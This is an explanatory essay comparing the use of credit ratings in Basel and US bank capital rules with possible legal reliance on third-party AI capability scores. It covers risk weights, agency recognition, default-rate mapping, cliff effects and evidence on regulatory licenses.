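# Credit ratings in Basel bank capital rules as a precedent for third-party AI capability scores

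## Bank capital, credit ratings and AI capability scores: the basics

A credit rating is a letter grade that a private rating agency gives to a borrower or a bond based on how likely it is to repay. From the 1930s, American regulators used these grades to decide which bonds a bank could buy. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from the United States and many other countries agree on common standards, later used them to set how much of its owners' money a bank must have behind a loan. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many mortgage securities with the best grades collapsed. Congress then told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, while the Basel Committee kept them and added checks.

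Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence may face a similar decision. Outside organizations test AI models and summarize the results as scores, which lawmakers could use to determine which models carry heavier legal duties. Bank regulators have decades of experience with private credit ratings that have legal consequences. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what the ratings and scores each measure and how the law uses them.

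### Why banks must hold capital

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and borrowings, which are its liabilities. Its loans and securities are its assets, and its capital is the difference between assets and liabilities, essentially the owners' stake. A bank that "holds capital" can still lend that money out, because capital is a source of funding rather than cash kept in a vault. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the bank still has $95 of assets against $92 of deposits, and its shareholders have absorbed the loss. A $10 loss would leave only $90 of assets, which wouldn't cover the deposits, and the bank would be insolvent.

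Owners have reasons to keep this cushion thin. Governments insure deposits and central banks lend to banks in trouble, so the public can bear part of the cost of a failure (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026). Sheila Bair, then head of the agency that insures American deposits, argued in June 2007 that "banks left to their own devices would maintain less capital" than is prudent, because investors consider a bank with government support safe. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, quotes the remark. Regulators therefore set a minimum, but it also limits how much a bank can lend, and Congress has argued over the right level for decades.

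If the minimum were the same share of every asset, banks would have a reason to prefer risky loans, which pay more interest and would need no more capital. Regulators deal with this by giving each kind of asset a risk weight, a percentage that scales the exposure (the amount the bank has at stake) before the minimum applies. The minimum for total capital is 8%, so the sum for a single loan is:

capital requirement = exposure × risk weight × 8%

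A $1,000,000 loan to a company requires $80,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and $16,000 at a risk weight of 20%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, in a version dated December 2019 that the committee has since replaced, gave the 20% weight to companies with the highest grades and the 100% weight to companies with no grade, so a high grade could cut the capital required for a loan to a fifth of the amount for an ungraded company.

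A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of each asset's exposure multiplied by its risk weight. Regulators watch the capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. The bank with $8 of capital and $100 of loans has a ratio of 8% if every loan has a risk weight of 100%, and 16% if every weight is 50%.

A risk-weighted capital ratio is only as accurate as its risk weights. Banks bought highly rated mortgage securities before 2008 partly because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, these offered a higher expected return than other assets with the same weight. A bank that wants more return for the same capital will look for assets whose risk the weights understate. American regulators therefore also impose a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires high-quality capital of at least 4% of total assets.

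### Who decides how risky a loan is

The Basel rules provide two ways to set a risk weight. Under the standardized approach, the rules fix the weights. For some classes of borrower, the bank looks up the weight using a grade from a recognized agency, meaning a rating agency whose grades the regulator accepts. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the risk with its own rating system, which its supervisor must first explicitly approve. The United States calls its version of the internal ratings-based approach the "advanced approach", and in mid-2026 required it only of its nine largest and most complex banks.

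A credit rating agency's grade lets a regulator distinguish between borrowers without relying on the bank's own assessment. A regulator who sets one risk weight for all companies treats a failing retailer like a profitable utility. A bank could use its own model to distinguish them, but it would need less capital whenever the model underestimated risk. Whether the rating agency is disinterested depends on who pays it.

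### What a rating agency does

Lawrence J. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* starts from the problem that a borrower usually knows more than the lender about whether the loan will be repaid. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and few investors can study every issuer (the company, government or other body that borrows by selling the bond). A rating agency collects information about issuers and publishes a judgment. White observes that agencies prefer to call this judgment an "opinion" because the word lets them claim the constitutional protection of a publisher when investors sue.

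The usual scale runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower is already in default. Pluses and minuses mark finer steps. Moody's writes its grades differently (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on), and the California State Treasurer's *What Credit Ratings Mean* shows the scales side by side. Grades of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or better are called "investment grade". Lower grades are called "speculative", "high yield" or, informally, "junk".

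S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) reports, for each year from 1981 to 2024, the share of companies in each letter grade that defaulted within the year.

| S&P grade | Average default rate within a year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
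| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

On average, the ratings rank default risk correctly at every step, but the default rate for a single letter varies widely from year to year. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. *The credit rating industry* (1994), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that ratings ranked default risk accurately but that a given letter meant different things in different years and at different agencies. It also found that regulations made no explicit adjustment for the differences between agencies. A grade is a place in a ranking, but a rule that attaches a fixed capital charge to a grade treats it as a fixed amount of risk. S&P's figures are limited as evidence because they are the agency's assessment of its own work and cover only companies, so they exclude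 the mortgage securities that caused the trouble in 2008.

The investment-grade line, between BBB and BB, matters because investors and regulators have agreed to act on it. The table shows no natural boundary there, since the average default rate rises fourfold from BBB to BB, but fivefold from BB to B and almost ninefold from B to CCC/C.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, also warns in its *Updated Investor Bulletin* that a rating doesn't cover the price of a bond or the risk that nobody will want to buy it later. Some agencies grade only the likelihood of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. There is no agreed method for measuring how accurate ratings are.

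Credit rating agencies registered with the SEC are called "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The Basel term for a recognized agency is "external credit assessment institution", or ECAI. The SEC examines registered agencies, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of their ratings or their methods, and the SEC says that registration is not an endorsement. Ten agencies were registered in March 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) reports that three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, took 91% of the revenue.

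### From investor-paid to issuer-paid ratings

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds. He and his early competitors sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. The business was tiny by modern standards. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, cite a 1974 study which found that Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935.

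Around 1970 the agencies began to charge the issuers instead. Smith and Wright, who worked from the SEC's archives and the newspapers of the time, date the change to a series of steps between 1968 and 1970; Moody's plan to charge for corporate ratings reached the press on October 1, 1970. Nobody has established the reason for certain. White lists four candidates:

- Cheap photocopying let investors copy a friend's manual instead of buying one.
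- The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened the bond market, and issuers became willing to pay for a certificate of soundness.
- The agencies realized, belatedly, that issuers needed ratings in order to sell bonds to banks and insurers, whose regulators required them to heed ratings.
- Information businesses can often charge either side of the market, as newspapers charge both readers and advertisers, and which side ends up paying may be partly accident.

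White doubts the Penn Central story, since frightened investors should also have been willing to pay more for good information. Smith and Wright date the start of the change to 1968, so a bankruptcy in 1970 cannot explain it, though it may have helped the later steps along. The evidence does not settle whether regulation explains the change, but that explanation would matter most for any comparison with AI, because it would mean that regulatory demand for ratings helped to change who paid for them.

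The new fees paid for large staffs of analysts. By 1995 S&P employed 800 and Moody's 560, according to a history that Smith and Wright summarize. The fees also gave agencies a reason to please the companies they rated, although by White's account some thirty years passed before the arrangement failed, in the market for mortgage securities.

### Capability scores, evaluators and default tiers

A capability score is a number that summarizes how well an AI model performs on a set of tests. It might be the share of software vulnerabilities the model finds in a collection of programs, or an index that combines results from many tests.

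A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. Some writers use the term more strictly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, distinguishes testing by the developer, by contractors ("second-party"), and by outsiders with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. Under this stricter definition, a rating agency that takes fees from the issuer would be a second party. The broader definition suits a comparison with rating agencies better because it applies regardless of who pays the evaluator.

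A default tier is a standard set of legal duties that applies to a model unless a regulator decides otherwise. ("Default" here does not mean failure to repay.) Banking law already has tiers that depend on a number. For example, an American bank whose total capital ratio falls below 8% becomes "undercapitalized" and must stop paying dividends and, within 45 days, send its regulator a plan to restore its capital.

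Numerical triggers in AI law have mostly been based on compute, the number of operations used to train a model, rather than on capability. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and was 10^26 in a Biden administration executive order, since rescinded. Bommasani and colleagues regard compute as an easy first filter but a weak guide to risk, partly because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve. They suggest that a law aimed at the misuse of dangerous abilities could sort models by tests of those abilities, but concede that it is still unclear which tests can be trusted for this. Under the AI Act, a model above the compute threshold counts by default as posing "systemic risk". An annex also allows the regulator to consider other evidence, including benchmark results, so a score can inform the regulator's decision but does not trigger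 any duty on its own.

Suppose a law went further and provided that any model that an approved evaluator scores above X carries duties Y unless the regulator decides otherwise. Which lessons of credit ratings would apply? The approved evaluator would correspond to the recognized rating agency in bank rules, the score to the letter grade, and the duties to the capital requirement.

### Measuring capability, judging risk and auditing compliance

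This question is about measuring capability, which people often confuse with two other tasks. If a model finds 70 of the 100 vulnerabilities in a test set, that result is a measurement, and another evaluator can try to reproduce it with the same model and tests.

The risk a model poses depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how quickly software makers fix their products. If two models had identical capability scores, but one was available only to a few vetted customers and the other was free for anyone to download, a sensible regulator would judge their risks differently. The terms "capability" and "risk" are easily confused. Bommasani and colleagues themselves give a model's performance at cyberattacks, which is a measure of capability, as an example of a risk evaluation.

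In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a company did what the law or its own policy required, such as running the tests it had promised. Bills considered in Illinois and New York in 2025 proposed annual third-party audits of this kind for the largest developers' safety protocols. An auditor could find no faults with a company whose model had the highest capability score, since good record-keeping does not make a model less capable.

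A credit rating is closer to a judgment of risk than to a measurement. It is an agency's forecast of whether a borrower will repay, and it may rest partly on a subjective view of the borrower's management. A capability score records what a model did on a particular set of tests. If a law uses that score to assign duties, whoever sets the threshold score has to judge what level of ability is dangerous.

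## How Basel's standardized approach turns a rating into a capital charge

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), or Basel I, based risk weights mainly on the kind of borrower and did not use credit ratings. Supervisors from twelve countries agreed that their international banks would reach a capital ratio of 8% by the end of 1992. The five risk weights ranged from 0% to 100%. Every private company had a weight of 100%, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital whether the company was among the safest in the country or close to bankruptcy. The committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use them in place of commercial judgment when setting prices.

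The weight of a loan to a government or bank depended on whether the borrower's country belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Loans to OECD governments normally had a weight of 0%. Loans to other governments had a weight of 100%, unless they were in the borrower's own currency and the lending bank had funded them in that currency. Loans to banks in OECD countries had a weight of 20%. Loans to banks elsewhere had a weight of 20% for terms of up to a year and 100% for longer terms.

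The committee had also considered a simpler line between domestic and foreign borrowers, but most of the banks that commented on its draft preferred a group of creditworthy countries. They argued that some foreign countries were much more likely than others to run short of the currency needed to repay. The committee ranked a political argument as most important. Members of the European Community had committed to treating claims on each other's governments and banks alike, and a line between domestic and foreign borrowers would have worked differently inside and outside the Community.

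Like a compute threshold in AI law, OECD membership was easy to check but only loosely related to risk.

### How ratings entered the rules

Basel II, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004, made the risk weight depend on a letter grade. For companies, *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II on minimum capital, had four bands of grades and a separate weight for unrated companies. The committee revised the bands in 2017. It set January 2023 as the start date for the revised text, but each country has to write the text into its own rules, and some are still phasing it in. The revision includes a separate method for countries that don't allow ratings in capital rules.

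| Company's grade | Basel I (1988) | Basel II (2004) | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A- | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| BB+ to BB- | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below BB- | 100% | 150% | 150% |
| No rating | 100% | 100% | 100% (85% for small companies) |

Basel II gave companies rated BBB and BB the same weight, so a company could lose its investment grade without changing how much capital its banks needed. The 2017 revision lowered the weight for BBB to 75%. This fits S&P's default record better, but it also means that a company's loss of investment grade now raises the capital its banks need.

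Governments and banks have their own bands. For banks, Basel II let each national supervisor choose whether to use the grade of the bank's home government or the bank's own grade.

| Grade | Governments, 2004 and 2017 | Banks, 2004, by home government's grade | Banks, 2004, by own grade | Banks, 2017, by own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A- | 20% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
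| BBB+ to BBB- | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| BB+ to B- | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below B- | 150% | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| No rating | 100% | 100% | 50% | 40%, 75% or 150% |

The weights for governments did not change in 2017. In both versions, a supervisor may set a lower weight for its own government's debt in the local currency, so the grades matter most when banks lend to foreign governments. Supervisors may also accept the country risk scores of export credit agencies, which insure exporters against foreign customers who don't pay.

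For loans to banks, the 2017 revision dropped the method based on the rating of the borrowing bank's home government. It also ruled out ratings that assume a government would rescue the bank, unless a government owns it. Supervisors may allow such ratings for up to five more years. A bank that lends to an unrated bank must sort it into one of three classes, based on its ability to repay and whether it meets its published capital requirements. The risk weights for the three classes are 40%, 75% and 150%, falling to 30% for the best-capitalized banks in the top class.

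### Which agencies count

Each country's supervisor decides which agencies to recognize, and may accept an agency's ratings for some kinds of borrower but not others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets eight criteria:

- Objectivity: the agency's method must be rigorous and systematic, and the agency must have tested it against past experience. The method must have existed for at least one year, and preferably three, before recognition.
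- Independence: the agency should resist political and economic pressure, and should not delay a downgrade because of its consequences. It should separate its rating business from its other businesses.
- Transparency: the agency should publish its ratings, the main reasons for them and its general methods, and should state whether the issuer took part. Private ratings must at least be open on equal terms to institutions with a legitimate interest.
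- Disclosure: the agency should disclose its conflicts of interest, how it earns its fees, what each grade means and how often borrowers with that grade have defaulted.
- Resources: the agency needs enough skilled analysts to keep in regular contact with the managers of the companies they rate.
- Credibility: investors, insurers and trading partners should rely on the ratings, and the agency must protect confidential information.
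- No abuse of unsolicited ratings: the agency must not publish a rating that nobody requested in order to press a company into paying for one.
- Cooperation: the agency should tell the supervisor about significant changes to its methods and share its data.

An earlier version of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standard had only the first six criteria, although it already warned supervisors about the misuse of unsolicited ratings. The current version also has more detailed disclosure rules. An agency must disclose when the rated company pays for the rating, and should disclose when a single client supplies 10% or more of its annual revenue. Agencies that take fees from the companies they rate can still qualify, because the committee addresses that conflict of interest mainly through disclosure.

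The credibility criterion is weaker than it looks because some investors rely on ratings to comply with regulation, and their reliance is poor evidence that the ratings are good.

### Checking grades against defaults

Once a supervisor has recognized a rating agency, it must decide which risk weight applies to each of the agency's grades. This step, called mapping, lets the supervisor account for differences between agencies' scales.

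The main evidence is the three-year cumulative default rate, which is the share of borrowers with a given grade on a given date that defaulted within the next three years. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) recommends that supervisors compare an agency's average rate over ten yearly groups of borrowers (in 2024, for example, the groups from 2012 to 2021) with a long-run reference rate. It also recommends comparing the agency's two most recent three-year rates with two ceilings, the monitoring level and the trigger level.

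| Grade | Long-run reference rate | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA–AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

The committee set the ceilings with simulations based on the major agencies' default histories. The monitoring level corresponds to the 99th percentile of the simulated results and the trigger level to the 99.9th. A new agency may not have ten years of data, so a supervisor can ask it to estimate its own long-run rates and later hold it to those estimates.

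Under an annex to Basel II, if the default rate for one of an agency's grades rises above the monitoring level, the supervisor should ask the agency why borrowers with that grade are defaulting so often. If the agency has become too lenient, the supervisor should move the grade into a worse risk category. If the rate is above the trigger level for two years in a row, the supervisor should presume that the agency is too lenient and move the grade, unless the supervisor finds another cause, such as a natural disaster. The grade can return to its old category once its default rate has stayed below the monitoring level for two consecutive years.

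These benchmarks are guidance, and a supervisor can keep the risk weight unchanged and encourage banks to hold extra capital instead. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reissued the full annex in 2019, and the numbers in the 2026 guideline are the same as those in Basel II.

Mapping lets supervisors test private grades against borrowers' later defaults, but the test is weak for the safest grades. The trigger level for AAA–AA is 1.2%, which is twelve times the reference rate for those grades and higher than the reference rate for BBB. An agency could therefore give AA grades to borrowers that default as often as typical BBB borrowers without reaching the trigger. The margin is wide to allow for chance. Among 500 borrowers rated AAA or AA, the reference rate implies an average of half a default over three years, so two or three defaults could be bad luck.

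The test is also slow. If an agency lowered its standards at the start of one year, the three-year default rate for that year's group would not be known until the end of the third year, and a second consecutive breach could not be confirmed until the end of the fourth. By then banks could have bought many more bonds with inflated grades.

The annex also works less well when several agencies become lenient together. Simultaneous breaches by several agencies count as a possible sign of a temporary shock, in which case supervisors may keep the old weights. Supervisors should still check that looser standards are not the cause, but comparing the agencies with one another would help little with that.

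### When agencies disagree

Large borrowers often have more than one rating, and the ratings may lead to different risk weights. A bank tells its supervisor which recognized agencies it will use. It must use their ratings consistently, both for capital and for its own risk management, and may not switch between agencies to get better ratings. If none of its chosen agencies has rated a borrower, the bank treats that borrower as unrated.

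With one rating, the bank uses the risk weight for that grade. With two ratings that carry different weights, it uses the higher weight. With three or more, it uses the higher of the two lowest weights. If three agencies rate a company AA, A and BB, the weights are 20%, 50% and 100%, and the bank applies 50%.

A second rating can therefore never lower a borrower's weight, and a third can never raise it. For example, a company rated A by one agency and BB by another has a weight of 100%. A third rating of A would lower the weight to 50%, while a B would leave it at 100%. This gives a company with one good and one bad rating a reason to seek another opinion. The ban on switching applies to banks, so issuers can still choose which agencies to hire.

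### Why having no rating can be better than having a bad one

A bank that lends $100 million to a company rated B needs $12 million of capital. If the same company had no rating, the bank would need only $8 million. Unrated small companies, those with annual sales of up to €50 million, get a risk weight of 85%, which is even lower than the 100% weight for a BB rating.

Giving unrated companies a lower weight than B-rated ones is partly justified. Unrated companies range from very sound to very weak, so a single weight for all of them has to be reasonable on average, while a B rating is specific evidence of high risk. The reference default rate for that grade is 20% over three years. But companies can choose whether to be rated, which weakens the justification. A company that expects a B can go without a rating, and its banks will then need a third less capital to lend to it than if it were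 rated B.

The committee's rules prevent a bank from escaping a borrower's bad rating by giving that borrower an unrated loan. If one of the borrower's debts has a bad rating, the bank must apply that debt's risk weight to any unrated loan that ranks equal to or below it in bankruptcy. A good rating extends only to unrated loans that rank equal to or above the rated debt. These rules don't help when the borrower has no rating at all. Ratings also don't carry over between companies in the same group, so a subsidiary of a B-rated parent can still count as unrated.

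Basel II also directed supervisors to raise the risk weight for unrated companies where defaults in their country justified it. An unrated company could not have a lower risk weight than its home government. The 2017 revision drops this floor for companies but keeps a version of it for foreign-currency loans to unrated banks.

Unrated banks used to have a larger advantage over low-rated ones. Where a supervisor used banks' own credit ratings, Basel II gave unrated banks a risk weight of 50%, half the weight for a bank rated BB. Under the three classes introduced in 2017, a weak unrated bank can receive a weight of 150%. A law that assigned duties by capability score would need a similar rule for unscored AI models, or developers of powerful models would have a reason to avoid evaluation.

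### The cliff effect

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a company rated BB-, and the agency downgrades the company by one step, to B+. Under the 2017 revision the calculation changes as follows:

before: $100 million × 100% × 8% = $8 million

after: $100 million × 150% × 8% = $12 million

The bank needs $4 million more capital even if the company has not missed a payment. If the bank was already at the 8% minimum, it must raise that money or shrink the rest of its business, for example by selling $50 million of other loans that have a weight of 100%.

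This is a cliff effect, in which a small change in a grade or score near a boundary causes a large change in obligations. Company ratings have four such boundaries.

| One-step downgrade of a $100 million loan | Capital before | Capital after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA- to A+ | $1.6 million | $4 million | 150% |
| A- to BBB+ | $4 million | $6 million | 50% |
| BBB- to BB+ | $6 million | $8 million | 33% |
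| BB- to B+ | $8 million | $12 million | 50% |

The largest proportional increase in risk weight comes between two very safe grades, while larger changes in risk within a band don't affect the weight. A company that falls two steps from BB+ to BB- keeps its weight of 100%. One that falls from B to CCC keeps its weight of 150%, although S&P's average default rate for CCC is almost nine times the rate for B.

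A rule can avoid such large steps. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the weight rises gradually with the probability of default, but the bank estimates that probability itself. In examples for company loans that the Basel Committee published with Basel II, raising the probability from 0.75% to 1.00% increased the weight from about 83% to 92%.

A capability threshold for AI models could have the same problem. If heavier duties began at a score of 70, a model that scored 69 would be exempt from them all, even if the one-point difference were within the test's margin of error.

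### Steeper charges for securitizations

A securitization pools many loans, such as mortgages, and pays investors from the borrowers' repayments. Investors buy slices called tranches, and the senior tranche takes losses last. A thin junior tranche can lose its whole value when only a small part of the pool defaults, so its risk weight needs to rise much faster as its rating falls.

The Basel Committee's *Securitisation* has a separate weight for almost every step on the rating scale. The weight also depends on the tranche's seniority, how long it has left to run and, if it isn't senior, how thick it is. These are some of the weights for tranches with five years to run, beside the 2017 weights for companies:

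| Grade | Company | Senior tranche | Non-senior tranche, before the thickness adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| A | 50% | 65% | 180% |
| BBB | 75% | 105% | 310% |
| BB | 100% | 180% | 760% |
| B | 150% | 340% | 1,050% |
| Below CCC- | 150% | 1,250% | 1,250% |

A weight of 1,250% multiplied by the 8% minimum is 100%, so the bank must fund the whole investment with capital. The committee also applies stricter conditions to securitization ratings. The agency should normally publish them for free, along with an analysis of how they would change under different assumptions. A bank can't use a rating that partly depends on the bank's own promise to support the securitization.

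For non-senior tranches, the Basel Committee adjusts the weight with this formula:

risk weight = weight from the table × (1 − thickness)

Thickness is the share of the pool that the tranche covers, and the formula caps it at 50%. No tranche may have a risk weight below 15%, or below that of a senior tranche with the same rating and maturity.

The Central Bank of the UAE's *External Ratings-Based Approach* gives the example of a non-senior tranche rated BB+ with two years to run. The tranche starts to take losses once the pool has lost 5% and is worthless once the pool has lost 30%, so its thickness is 25%. The table gives a risk weight of 470% for one year and 580% for five. Two years is a quarter of the way between them, so the weight is 497.5%. Multiplying by 0.75 to adjust for thickness reduces it to about 373%. A bank with $100 million in this tranche would need almost $30 million of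 capital, compared with $8 million for a loan of the same size to a company rated BB+.

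## What happens to ratings when the law relies on them

Under the 2017 Basel rules, a bank that lends $100 million to a company rated AA needs $6.4 million less capital than if the company were rated BB, even if the AA rating gives the bank no new information. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) called this kind of value a "regulatory license", meaning what a rating is worth because the law rewards it, apart from any information it carries. *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (Partnoy, 2009) compared it to a driver's license, a permit to take part in a regulated activity.

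Most ratings have both kinds of value. Investors pay more for an AA bond than for a BB bond because the AA borrower is less likely to default, and some also pay more because their regulator treats the bond more favorably. If an AI law exempted models with low capability scores from certain duties, a low score would carry a regulatory license too, whether or not it was accurate.

### How American rules came to rely on ratings

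American regulators adopted ratings soon after the ratings had performed badly. *Credit rating agency liability in Europe* (Verheij, 2021) recounts that issuers defaulted in the Great Depression, agencies had to downgrade many bonds below investment grade, and investors were no longer willing to pay for ratings. In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid. Banks had to write lower-rated bonds down to market value and charge half of the loss against capital. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a bond now worth $70. The bank's capital would fall by $15 if the bond was rated BB but would not change if it was rated BBB.

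On February 15, 1936, the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying bonds that were predominantly speculative, as "recognized rating manuals" defined the term. If a bond's eligibility was in doubt, at least two manuals had to support it. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test, according to Partnoy. Missouri's bankers objected that private agencies had never before been allowed to judge which investments were sound, and that the agencies' record didn't justify it. That May the Comptroller told California's bankers that directors were still responsible for their banks' investments, and that checking a bond's rating did not fully meet that responsibility.

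The 1936 ruling did not list the manuals that counted, so new agencies could still compete. But in 1975, the SEC began to use ratings in its capital rule for brokers. When calculating its capital, a broker had to deduct a percentage of each bond's market value, called a haircut, based on the bond's rating. Only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies counted, and the SEC's staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC never defined the term or specified how another agency could qualify. It recognized four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. White (2009) told the Senate that such rules gave the agencies' judgments "the force of law" and that the SEC's list became a barrier to new competitors.

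Regulators of insurers, pension funds and money market funds also came to rely on the recognized agencies. By Partnoy's count, a database of securities regulation alone contained more than 1,000 citations of the SEC's term for them by the late 1990s. The Federal Reserve's *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011), which Congress ordered as a step toward removing ratings from federal rules, identified 46 references to ratings in the Fed's own regulations. Most were in its capital rules, which gave a security backed by a pool of loans a risk weight of 20% if it was rated AAA or AA and 200% if it was rated BB. Another regulation limited a bank's dealings with its affiliates but exempted purchases of municipal bonds rated by a recognized agency, regardless of the grade.

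### Why legal reliance could make ratings less accurate

Partnoy's argument has three steps:

1. The law makes a good grade valuable to whoever issues or holds the bond.
2. Issuers and investors are then willing to pay for the grade even if they doubt the agency's judgment.
3. An agency that grades carelessly therefore loses less business than it would if investors were buying only information.

Partnoy imagines a private company that rates meat. Shoppers trust its ratings only while they are accurate, so the company would lose that trust if it praised bad meat. The government then requires everyone to buy meat with a "Grade A" seal from an approved rater. The company's reputation with the regulator now matters more than its reputation with shoppers, so it can give the seal to meat full of fat and filler as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval.

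Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, described a real case to the SEC in 1995. Insurance regulators required more capital for lower-rated bonds, so an insurer that wanted a risky, high-yield bond benefited if an agency overrated it. The agency and the investment bank earned their fees, the issuer sold its debt, and the insurer avoided the higher capital requirement. By McGuire's account, the inflated rating misled nobody, because the insurer knew what it was buying. The agency therefore escaped the usual penalty for a bad rating, the anger of deceived investors. The insurer's policyholders, whom the capital rule was meant to protect, bore the risk.

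McGuire's testimony carries some weight because Moody's benefited from the rules it criticized, although Partnoy suggests the firm may have expected to do even better under open competition.

The third step fails if the regulator checks agencies' accuracy and withdraws recognition from careless ones. The Basel Committee tries to do this by comparing grades with later defaults. The SEC had much weaker controls during the period Partnoy describes, because Congress did not give it a formal program for registering and examining agencies until 2006.

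### When reliance lowers accuracy and when it does not

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models the argument mathematically and finds that it holds only under some conditions. In the model, borrowers are good or bad depending on whether their projects are worth financing. A rating agency charges borrowers for ratings and decides how much to spend on telling the two types apart. Investors are rational, so they understand the agency's incentives and aren't fooled by inflated ratings. The law gives a high rating additional value, which investors will pay for.

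In this model, a legal advantage for high ratings always increases the number of high ratings, but it can make them more or less informative. As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 borrowers, and the agency can do a quick check that misjudges 20% of them or a careful check that misjudges 10%.

| Market | Check | Good borrowers rated A | Bad borrowers rated A | Total rated A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
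| 60 good, 40 bad | Quick | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| 60 good, 40 bad | Careful | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| 40 good, 60 bad | Quick | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| 40 good, 60 bad | Careful | 36 | 6 | 42 |

When most borrowers are good, careful checking produces more A ratings because it mainly keeps good borrowers from getting a low grade. A law that makes each A rating more valuable then gives the agency another reason to be careful. When most borrowers are bad, careful checking mainly catches bad borrowers and produces fewer A ratings, so the same law discourages it.

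If the legal advantage is large enough, the agency stops checking and gives everyone an A. Take the market with 60 good borrowers, and suppose that financing a good project creates $10 million of value, financing a bad one destroys $20 million, and the careful check costs $30 million in total. Let L be the value, in millions of dollars, that the law adds to each A rating. If the agency can collect all of this value in fees, its profit in millions is:

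careful check: (54 × 10) − (4 × 20) − 30 + 58L = 430 + 58L

A for everyone: (60 × 10) − (40 × 20) + 100L = −200 + 100L

The agency earns more from the careful check when L is below 15 and from rating everyone A when L is above 15. Above that point, investors know that an A means nothing, but they still buy the bonds for the legal advantage. If the careful check cost $240 million, the agency would switch at 10 rather than 15. This fits the model's prediction that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings of complex securities, which are expensive to analyze.

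The model gives regulators reason to worry about both whether the law uses grades and how much depends on them. It doesn't estimate the point at which a real agency would stop checking, and it treats the legal advantage as fixed, whereas a real regulator could reduce that advantage if grades became inflated.

### Evidence that the law changes what a grade is worth

The first step of Partnoy's argument is hard to test because a borrower with a better grade is usually also safer. Researchers need a case in which a rating's legal status changes but the information it conveys stays the same.

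Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied bond yields after the SEC recognized a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. The Canadian agency already rated many of the same companies as its larger competitors, so investors could compare their grades before recognition gave the DBRS grades legal force. After recognition, yields moved in the direction the DBRS grade implied. For each step by which a company's DBRS grade was higher than its grades from the other agencies, its borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

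The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated more favorably than the other agencies did. This fits the legal explanation better, since a favorable DBRS grade could qualify a company for legal benefits that the other agencies' grades had ruled out. If recognition had instead persuaded investors that DBRS's grades were more informative than they had thought, an unusually low grade should have raised yields just as a high one lowered them.

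The Comptroller's 1936 ruling provides an earlier test. *Costs of Rating-Contingent Regulation* (Bernstein 2017) compares companies on either side of the new investment-grade line just before and after the ruling, which surprised the market. Over six trading days, the shares of companies with speculative-grade bonds fell by about 4% relative to the others. Yields on speculative bonds rose by 12 to 25 basis points relative to investment-grade bonds. The shares of risky companies without debt did not fall similarly, so a general flight from risk is unlikely to explain the results. Within companies that had bonds on both sides of the line, yields also rose more on the speculative bonds, though this evidence is weaker because few such bonds traded.

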